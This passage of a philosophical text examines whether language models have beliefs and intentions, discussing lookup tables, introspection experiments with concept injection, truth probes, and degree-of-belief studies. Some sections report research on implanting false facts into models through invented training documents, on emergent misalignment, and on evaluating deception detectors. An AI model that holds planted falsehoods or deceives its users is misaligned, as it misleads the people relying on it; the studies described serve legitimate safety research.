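### Block's table of conversations

A tougher interrogator and a longer game would improve the Turing test, but Ned Block argued in 1981 that no test of this kind could be conclusive, because a machine could give sensible answers throughout just by looking them up. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When she replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and does the same again.

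Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses this machine to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

The table would have to be extremely large. Suppose that the interrogator sends n messages and that m different messages would make sense each time. Even with only one stored reply for each possible sequence of her messages, the table needs

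m + m² + … + mⁿ

entries, which is very close to mⁿ when m is large. If her messages are ten words long, and on average ten different words would make sense at each place, then m is 10¹⁰. The median game in Jones and Bergen's experiment had eight messages. If the interrogator sent four of them, the table would need about 10⁴⁰ entries. At one carbon atom per entry it would weigh some 200 billion tonnes. If she sent eight messages, it would need 10⁸⁰ entries, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

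In *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Shieber reports that physical limits on storing and transmitting information would prevent any memorising machine from passing a Turing test lasting more than a few seconds.

Block can accept all this, because his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. If it is, then intelligence can't simply consist in being disposed to give sensible answers. But sensible answers can still be good evidence of intelligence, just as looking like an apple is good evidence that something in a greengrocer's is an apple, even though wax apples are possible. Since nobody could build the table, we can rule out that a machine that converses well for an hour is using one.

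The table's origin also matters. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets a ground rule that no group of thinking beings may create the table by acting out replies to every possible input. Otherwise the good answers would be evidence of their intelligence, much as Cleanthes's books were evidence of an author. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead rejects Block's diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Behaviour could then remain the standard, but only if some of the table's answers reveal that lack, and Block has stipulated that none do.

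A language model is far too small to be Block's machine. The table for four short questions would have more than 10²⁹ entries for each weight in Llama 3 70B, so the model must produce most of its replies by a method that needs less storage. It might reason from a representation of the world, or it might rely on a large stock of memorised fragments and narrow rules that fail when a question is unusual enough.

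### Failures to generalise

Grzankowski and colleagues find that many arguments against ascribing minds to language models use what they call the robustness strategy. If a model has a certain capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one such task, we should be less confident that the capacity explains its successes. Similarly, a student who gets full marks on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on anyone else's has probably memorised the tutor's questions.

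In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, users found that models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Critics concluded that the models were repeating a familiar answer rather than reasoning about the story.

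People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though they know the Ark was Noah's. We don't infer from this that they can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). Models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is more like one caused by poor eyesight than one caused by an inability to count.

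How much a failure should count depends on how often a system that had the capacity would fail in the same way. By Bayes's theorem, a failure multiplies the odds that the system has the capacity by

P(failure, if it has the capacity) / P(failure, if it lacks the capacity).

Suppose a competent reasoner would miss the altered riddle 30 per cent of the time, and a system that could only match patterns would miss it 90 per cent of the time. One failure then divides by three the odds that the model is a competent reasoner rather than a pattern matcher. A system that can count but can't see letters would miscount the letters in "strawberry" about as often as one that can't count, so that failure is almost no evidence about whether a model can count. A critic who uses the robustness strategy should therefore find out why the model failed and test it again with that obstacle removed.

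Interpreting successes requires similar care. A developer may have trained the model on the test questions, and companies rarely disclose their training data. Researchers usually respond by writing new questions, but it is not obvious how new these must be. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle is probably not enough. But people also do better on puzzles that resemble ones they have seen before, so a critic can't demand that a model succeed without drawing on earlier examples.

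### Rival causal histories

The second debunking strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the etiological strategy, is to accept the behaviour but offer another explanation of where it came from. Some critics who use it argue that mental states are not needed to explain the behaviour. When a model solves a logic problem, for example, they say it was only trained to predict the next token on text that contains many such problems.

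A critic's non-mental explanation of a system's behavior counts against a mental one only if the two compete and the critic's is better. Often they don't compete, and assuming that they do is the redescription fallacy. For example, predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a small exercise in logic. The critic's explanation also isn't better merely because it is simpler. "It predicts the next token" fits every output a model could produce, so it gives no reason to expect one output over another.

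In a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model answers correctly because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also predict that a colleague who hasn't heard that a report was deleted will keep looking for it. If it has memorised the puzzle, it may well get the colleague's behaviour wrong. The two explanations can therefore be tested against each other, though both are compatible with training on next-token prediction.

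Other critics argue that a system's history rules out mental states altogether. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate or any representation of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may have learned to represent readers anyway. Developers train it further on estimates of which answers people will prefer, and keeping track of what a reader wants plausibly helps it produce those answers. Critics also need a reason to think that understanding requires a history of sharing thoughts with a listener, and cognitive science has not settled such questions.

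The etiological strategy is strongest when a model reports experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that training on human descriptions of experience is plausibly a complete explanation of why a model produces such descriptions, whether or not it experiences anything.

### Asking the model

A model's statements about its beliefs and intentions may not show that it has them. A model can do well on any test that depends on its words by reproducing what people typically say, which philosophers call the gaming problem. Its chain of thought is also open to doubt, since it may misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

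This makes a model's testimony less reliable, but not worthless. If a witness to a burglary has read every newspaper report about it, the police can still learn something by asking her about a detail that no newspaper printed. To test a model's reports about itself in the same way, researchers need a fact about its internal state that it could not have learned from human writing.

Lindsey (2026) creates such facts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using experiments first published in 2025. He prompted Anthropic's Claude models with "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. This gave a vector v representing the concept of dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought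 was about. At the same time, as in the experiments on persona vectors, he added αv to the activations at one layer, where α sets the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, did so before mentioning the concept in any other way, and wrote coherently.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, with α set to 2. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, it denied that there was any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

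Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. One was that the vectors make the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected them while it answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and it did not say yes more often. The other was that a vector for dust makes the model likely to mention dust, and that claiming to detect a thought gives it an opportunity to do so. He therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to bring up dust. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

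In another experiment, which did not ask the model to look inward, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it. When asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the vector for bread into the model's activations before the inserted word, it tended to accept the word as its own and say that it had meant it. The written conversation was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations.

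### Replications and the missing subject

The effect also appears in models other than Claude. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes experiments on open models, mainly a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights, in which the researchers injected a concept and stopped before the model wrote anything, so it could not discover the injection by noticing strange words in its own reply.

It is less clear whether models can identify what has been injected. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald replicated the effect in open models and found that a model can often detect that something is unusual but makes up what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which covers 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama, therefore scores detection and identification separately. Lederman and Mahowald also examined a rival explanation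 for detection. Injecting the concept of bread makes a model assign a higher probability to text about bread, so it may assign a low probability to an ordinary question. The model could infer from this that something is wrong without direct access to its own state.

Training improves both abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which, after a small amount of extra training, models detected injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and named 71.2 per cent of concepts that had not appeared in that training, with no false alarms. The low rates in the first experiments therefore don't measure what such systems could learn to do.

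Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even accurate self-reports by an AI system would not be introspection. She rejects the view that a system introspects if it represents its own mental states and uses the information to guide its behaviour. She also criticises an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan that relies on a similar view. They asked a model to estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, from text it had just written. Zakharova objects that anyone could make the same estimate from the same text. Similarly, if a person reads her own muddled paragraph about elephants and judges that its writer was anxious, she is interpreting a text just as any other reader would.

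Introspection, she argues, is different because people can't be wrong about whose state they are introspecting. Someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Somebody is hungry, but is it me?" When a model reads a text, however, whose text it is always remains an open question. This is a good objection to the temperature experiment, but concept injection largely avoids it. The injected vector isn't in any text that others could read, so if the model detects it directly, it detects it in its own processing.

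Zakharova also thinks that introspection takes time and needs a subject who lasts through it, and she follows Birch in denying that language models have such a subject. That argument is weakest in Lindsey's case, because the model detects the injection within a single reply, where later states draw directly on earlier ones through attention.

She is more persuasive when she says that many systems monitor themselves without introspecting. The immune system does, and so does a heating system whose thermostats share readings and send them to the owner's phone. A model that can tell that something is unusual, but not what, may have little more than an alarm. Lindsey hopes to show that the model also represents its own state as a thought, but accepts that his evidence for this is only indirect.

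Introspection is a poor test of belief. Dogs have beliefs they can't report, so a model that failed every one of these tests might still believe things. A model might also pass them all without believing anything, because having a concept, such as dust, is different from believing something about it.

### From concepts to attitudes

To close this gap, Chalmers has proposed propositional interpretability, a programme that aims to interpret a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. One of its goals is to log all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Friedman and Duede describe the usual approach, in which researchers list the functions of belief, look for an internal state that performs them, and call that state a belief if they find one.

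The search often begins with a probe, like the one that read the Othello board. Researchers give a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and train the probe to tell the true ones from the false. Some early probes did well on affirmative sentences and then failed on negated ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a likely reason. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences gives the score

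t(g + ps),

where g is the strength of a general signal for truth and s the strength of a second signal that reverses under negation. For affirmative sentences the score is t(g + s), which has the right sign. For negated ones it is t(g − s), which has the wrong sign whenever s is larger than g. The probe had learned a mixture of the two signals, and only sentences of a new kind could reveal it.

A probe that always gets the labels right may still have found something other than belief. Friedman and Duede argue this against current methods, using Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and argue and plan accordingly, without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides what someone does and has to fit with other things she accepts. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting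 to another, whereas what a person accepts can change with what is at stake. Telling them apart requires varying the evidence and the stakes separately and observing what the system does, which is not part of ordinary probing for truth.

They therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour in varied settings and use it to guide the search for internal mechanisms. Their example comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid jamming one another, and researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole body. The researchers later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produces much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

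An experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues is one of Friedman and Duede's examples of this approach. Models stated their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and made a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the question, both their statements and their choices often changed. This result is useful to anyone who relies on a model in long conversations, but as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, one can report it without mentioning beliefs. The models may have changed their beliefs, what they accepted for the conversation, or the role they were playing. Observing their behaviour in more settings might narrow down these explanations, but it would help to know whether the same internal state produced both the statement and the choice.

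### Four conditions on a good test

Suppose an agent has listed a folder and written that the report is missing, and an engineer wants to know whether it believes this. She should first try *new cases*, where the belief would affect the agent's behavior in ways its training is unlikely to have covered. She might ask how many attachments tomorrow's email will have, or offer a shortcut that works only if the report is still there.

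She must also *rule out a rival explanation*. The word "missing" in the last message might be enough to produce all this behaviour. If so, the agent should behave the same way when the message says that a different file is missing, so she needs to test that case as a comparison. Critics of research on whether AI systems scheme have complained that it often lacks such comparisons. Friedman and Duede borrow a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, by which a test is severe if a system would almost certainly fail it when the hypothesis is false. A test without the comparison is not severe, because an agent that merely reacts to the word would pass it.

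The third condition is a *causal intervention*. If a probe suggests that some state represents the report as missing, she can alter that state to represent the report as present, without changing the text, and see whether the agent tries to open the report. She should also make an equally large change in a random direction. Lindsey found that in 9 of 100 trials, random vectors at a higher strength led Opus 4.1 to say that it detected a thought, so some effects come from disturbing the system in any direction.

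Finally, the experimenter needs to specify whether she is ascribing a mental state to the model or to a virtual instance of it. Altering the stored keys and values of one conversation affects only that conversation, so the result is evidence about a virtual instance. Altering the weights may change every conversation, which makes the result evidence about the model. If she pools answers from a hundred separate conversations and finds them split sixty to forty, she has not yet shown that anything holds inconsistent beliefs, because the answers may come from a hundred believers who disagree or from one model with no settled view.

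How much weight the third condition deserves depends on what belief is. Nobody has altered Rudolfo's brain, and an interpretationist will say that nobody needs to, because believing something just is having a rich enough pattern of behaviour. But if a belief is an internal cause of behaviour, the first two conditions provide only indirect evidence. Even an interpretationist has a reason to intervene, because she can observe only a small part of the pattern, and knowing what produces that part helps her predict the rest.

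## Belief

An AI agent that has listed the files in a folder can carry the information that a report is missing without believing it. Its notes file may contain the sentence "The report is missing", but so may a sheet of paper, which has no beliefs. The agent may also assert that the report is missing only because a user asked it to help rehearse an apology. The model inside the agent may assign a high probability to "missing" as the next word after "The report is", but this is a prediction about text. Any good model will also assign a high probability to "flat" after "Flat-earthers think the Earth is", which doesn't show that it believes the Earth is flat.

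A system can store a sentence, assert it or predict a word in isolation, but a belief guides several different tasks at once, so it requires unity across those tasks. A system with a separate habit for each task might tell a colleague that a report is missing and search the backups, just as a believer would. But if the report then turned up in another folder, the system might tell the colleague it had been found and still keep searching the backups.

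### Conditions on a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) sets out what an internal state would have to be like to play the role of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual external ways of measuring belief work badly on language models. An economist can find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. But researchers can read and alter a model's activations far more precisely than they can a brain's activity. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a representation of truth, some way the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to work out what to write. They give four conditions, each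 of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the truth, such as the capitals of large countries. Beliefs can be false, but there would be little reason to ascribe them to a model if true beliefs did not help explain its successes. Accuracy is not enough, because the true answers on any list of settled questions are also easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners, and a probe may have found one of those properties instead. The failure of early probes on negated sentences suggests that this risk is real. In Herrmann and Levinstein's tests, the accuracy of one probe fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

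*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together. The model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and its marks should extend to sentences built with "and" and "not". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model won't mark the number as both probably even and probably odd. Coherence isn't enough either, since what is true in a well-plotted novel is also coherent.

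*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading a system's internal representations to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it, because other researchers found that the direction representing truth differed even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which ensures that the representation is useful to the people measuring it. This seems right, so a lack of uniformity is no great threat to unity. A person's brain might encode her beliefs about faces and about arithmetic quite differently, which would make them harder to find, but each belief could still guide many different actions.

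*Use* requires the model to rely on the marks to work out what to write, and it comes closest to the unity that belief needs. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it is marked false, and the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that such tests are harder for belief than for grammar. Honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things, so the experimenter has to know what the model is trying to do before she can predict an alteration's effect.

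### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026) have since tried to do so in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by asking whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something can predict the model's answers to many different questions.

The study uses three kinds of problem in which the model has to judge whether something unknown is true. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second comes from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a transcript of a game, limited to what one innocent player could see, and judges whether a particular other player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads a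 description of two versions of a survey experiment and judges whether people who saw version A gave higher answers on average than people who saw version B.

For each kind of problem, Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases and gave nine models 16 prompts about every case. In three prompts, they asked how likely the unknown was, either as a number, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. In the other thirteen, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other twelve gave a rule framed in one of three ways. They could tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least one third, offer a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, or state that missing a case was twice as bad as screening someone needlessly. Anyone who only wants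 the best average result should make the same choice under all three. They also used thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, with matching bets and costs.

They then supposed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that apart from chance the model's answers depend only on z. They also required a higher z to make the model more likely to act. Without some such restriction the hypothesis would be empty, because the digits of a single number could encode any list of sixteen answers. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, one version of their formula is

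logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). The slope β measures how sharply the model's choices respond to its belief, and α is a general leaning towards acting or against it.

Suppose that z is 0.6, the threshold is one third, the slope β is 2 and α is 0. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for z and 0.5 for the threshold, a ratio of 3. A slope of 2 squares this ratio, giving odds of 9 to 1, so the model acts with probability 0.9. If z were 0.2, its odds would be half those of the threshold, and the model would act with probability 0.2. A steeper slope brings the model closer to always following the rule. With β at 10 and z at 0.6, it would act more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

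Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations to some of the cases and tested them on others. In each new case they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. One measure of success was the concordance index, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The other was R-squared, the proportion by which the predictions reduced the squared error compared with always predicting the average answer. For the most capable models, the concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R-squared was 60 to 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability.

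Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference to the predictions. If a model's bets had depended on one state and its medical advice on another, the second number should have improved the predictions, so this result is some evidence that both depend on the same state.

The predictions also transferred to new kinds of question. Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three kinds of problem, and finally changed both at once. R-squared stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the best models, but the predictions became much less accurate for weaker ones. The transfer would be unexpected if a model had only a collection of unrelated habits, because knowing how it screens patients would not help predict how it bets on werewolves.

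Weaker models were also more sensitive to framing. They often needed to be surer of something to bet on it than to act on it under an equivalent rule. The strongest models largely lacked this bias, and the probabilities that the best of them gave when asked directly accounted for over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all their other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models can usefully count as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

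A sceptic might object that a risk calculator could do as well. If it computed a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compared the result with whatever threshold it received, one number would predict its decisions perfectly. The sixteen answers also came from separate runs of the model, each of which read the profile afresh, so no single state in one conversation produced them all. The runs shared the same weights, which dispose the model to assess the same patient in much the same way each time. This is a real form of unity, and a much more general one than the calculator has, because the same model also judges players in a game and predicts survey results. But someone who thinks that a belief must be an internal cause would want to find the state that produces these assessments and alter it. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that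 the models believe anything.

They also examined whether beliefs are better ascribed to a model or to one instance of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. In a second version with all sixteen prompts, answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually predicted other answers after the same piece better than they predicted answers after a different one, but predictions across different pieces were still better than chance. The weights therefore seem to give all instances a similar starting view, which each then develops differently.

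The experiments tested only standalone decisions in which every unknown had two possible values. Smolin and Wilder leave to later work the question of whether ascribing beliefs predicts behaviour as well in longer tasks. They also warn that models may form and revise beliefs by quite different means from people, even when their behaviour is similar.

### Implanted facts

Researchers have also studied belief by trying to produce it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) presented models with 24 false claims and measured how deeply the models held them. They tested whether a model used a claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally as it represents true claims.

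One of the false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. A model that could only repeat this claim would have done poorly on the tests. The tests included writing software for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly very hot ovens wear out.

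Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model. Editing the weights that seemed to store the fact worked badly, and often changed one consequence of the fact but not the others. A model given a persuasive prompt used the fact in related tasks, but often gave it up when someone argued against it. The most effective method was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the fact was true. These models used most of the facts widely. They also usually kept to the facts after being told that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense, and after another model had argued against the facts for four turns.

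The prompt seems to have produced something like the defence lawyer's acceptance of her client's innocence, while the documents seem to have produced something closer to belief. But resistance to argument is a sign of belief only up to a point, because believers are also supposed to respond to evidence. A cook who kept baking at 450 degrees after burning every cake would still have a belief, but she wouldn't be responding to evidence as a believer should.

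The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned from its documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it said the law was false. Davidson's holism suggests a possible reason. The model could adopt a new baking temperature with few other changes, but the new law of gravity conflicted with much of what it had already learned about planets and still retained after the training.

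Evidence from inside the models was mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or documents. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. It picked out most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented events from after the model's original training data ended. The differences it found do not necessarily show disbelief. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that.

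*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), a follow-up study, shows how hard it is to score belief fairly. Sutradhar and Roger used documents about ten thousand false facts to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew, then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the proportion of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 per cent before training to 86 per cent afterwards. But the model still abandoned these facts under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about one fact did.

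Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as a failure if it cites the prompt as its source, but citing a source is compatible with belief. Someone who says "according to the timetable, it leaves at six" normally believes that it leaves at six. They also trained a version of the model to stop mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores but, as they acknowledge, made them harder to trust. They say they use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes.

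### Beliefs that change with the context

These experiments treat a belief as something that should stay the same across contexts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model's beliefs often change with context. Researchers testing a deception detector need examples in which a model says something it does not believe. They commonly establish what the model believes in one context and call it deceptive if it says the opposite in another, which assumes that the belief stayed the same.

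Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen through most kinds of questioning, though strong contrary evidence could make it stop. When the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the claim was less persistent. The researchers conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself. In another test, the instructions made Gemini a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. It answered in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and racing heart. When asked to stop role-playing after prompts of this kind, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly.

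They conclude that the beliefs of language models depend much more on context than those of people or animals, and are also harder to infer. If a dog walks past a closed cupboard that contains food, we can guess that it doesn't know about the food, because we know that dogs want to eat. We are much less sure what a model wants. A chatbot also does little except produce text, so there may be no separate action to check its words against. The lack of actions is less of a problem for an agent that can open folders and restore files.

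The Qwen example is less damaging to the idea of stable belief than it may seem. Such instructions are normally reliable evidence of which model is running, and Gemini had little other evidence during the conversation. A patient with amnesia who reads a name on her hospital wristband will also change her mind about who she is. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in what a model states or does after receiving more context. This definition is convenient for experiments, but it covers both learning from a good report and giving in to a persistent user. Only changes that have little to do with evidence count against ascribing beliefs to the model.

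Role-play can produce changes of that sort, but a model playing a historical figure mostly keeps its own representation of what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured how much this representation changes in models playing fifteen characters, including Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light. It used a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it speak as the character almost every time, but raised the scores of the character's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs 14 per cent of the time. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the misaligned model defended 56 per cent of the false claims in its test.

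A language model's internal representations can change greatly during some conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated factual answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They chose a direction that still did so when a prompt declared an "opposite day" and told the model to give wrong answers. They then gave the model a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the two answers to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences had swapped positions along this direction, while answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, had hardly moved. This happened even when the model had not written the conversation itself. A science-fiction story had a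 much weaker effect when the text clearly presented it as a story.

The model may have come to believe that it was conscious, or the direction may represent which answer is right for the role the model is playing, which matches the truth as long as the role is that of an ordinary assistant. Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit an explanation in terms of roles. Either way, a probe that identifies beliefs correctly at the start of a conversation may misidentify them later, so Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity can fail across contexts as well as across subjects. But the results on general questions are evidence against the view that a model has no settled beliefs at all, since whatever changed on the subject of consciousness had almost no effect on questions about physics.

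### Fragmented and in-between belief

People's beliefs aren't entirely consistent either. David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, which can't all be true. He explained that his beliefs were in separate fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Few people would conclude from this inconsistency that he had no beliefs about the street.

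Eric Schwitzgebel describes people who are in between believing something and not believing it. In one of his examples, a man learns that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but sets off towards it the next morning out of habit. If asked, he would say at once that the bridge was closed. Schwitzgebel treats belief as a pattern of dispositions, so he thinks there may be no simple answer to whether the man believes the bridge is closed, even though we can say exactly what he is disposed to do.

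The model that learned the false law of gravity resembles both men. It has one fragment for solving problems and another for criticising texts, and the best way to answer whether it believes the law may be to describe when it relies on the law. A model's inconsistency therefore doesn't by itself show that it believes nothing, unless we are also willing to conclude that Lewis believed nothing.

This reply has limits. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that Lewis himself, like Davidson, required some coherence before ascribing any beliefs. His own fragmented beliefs met this requirement, because each fragment was coherent and guided much of what he did. A model that gave a different answer for every rewording would have no fragments of that size. Lewis could also reconcile his fragments. When he noticed the contradiction, he revised his beliefs and concluded that the street and the railway both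 ran roughly north-east to south-west.

A system can thus be inconsistent to a good degree and still be said to have a belief, provided that one can say in general terms where the inconsistency occurs. From the description "It uses the false law in calculations but not in criticism", an observer can still predict what the model will do with a new calculation. If the observer could only list the wordings that produced each answer, ascribing a belief would add nothing to the list. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments do well by this standard, and the weaker ones meet it only partly. Llama playing Darwin mostly fails to believe in the aether, because it asserts that the aether exists but seldom defends the claim.

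An experimenter could test whether a model connects its separate fragments of belief within a single conversation. She could show the model its own solution to a gravity problem in which it had used a false law, ask it to check that law, and then set it another problem. If it corrected the law and used the right one from then on, it would have done roughly what Lewis did. If it said the law was false but went straight back to using it, she would have better reason to ascribe two habits to it than one belief.

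## Intention

An agent that believes a report is missing may do nothing about it. If an engineer says that the agent *intends* to restore the report, she is claiming that it has decided to do so and that the decision will still guide it when it gets to the backups. Intention depends on continuity more than belief does, because it has to connect a decision to a later action.

### Goals, desires, functions and predictions

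Bratman argues that a person can aim at a goal without intending to achieve it. In his example, an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Hitting each target is a goal of his, since he aims at it and corrects his shots. But he can't sensibly intend to hit both, because a person's intentions have to fit into a plan that he could carry out. He has no more reason to intend to hit one than the other, so Bratman concludes that he intends neither.

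A desire isn't enough for an intention, because someone can want to do something without having decided to do it. A designed function isn't enough either, because it comes from the people who made the thing. A smoke alarm's function is to wake people, but only its makers and owners intend anyone to wake up.

In a language model, predictions about its own behaviour are the hardest thing to distinguish from intentions. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention. A speaker would justify the prediction by giving evidence that it will come true, but would justify the intention by giving reasons for taking a walk. When a model writes "I will now check the backups", it may only be producing what an assistant would probably write at that point.

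Another of Anscombe's examples suggests how to tell the difference. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in his writing. We can apply this to a model by looking at what it does when its behaviour departs from what it wrote. If it wrote that it would check the backups, didn't, and then goes back and checks them, the sentence worked like the shopper's list.

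### Anscombe's question "why?"

Anscombe holds that an act is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She imagines a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. Each reason describes more of what he is doing, and he does all of it intentionally. But if the pump is also clicking out a rhythm and he hasn't noticed, he will reject the question "Why are you making that rhythm?" by saying that he didn't know he was. If he said "No particular reason" instead, he would be accepting the question and answering it.

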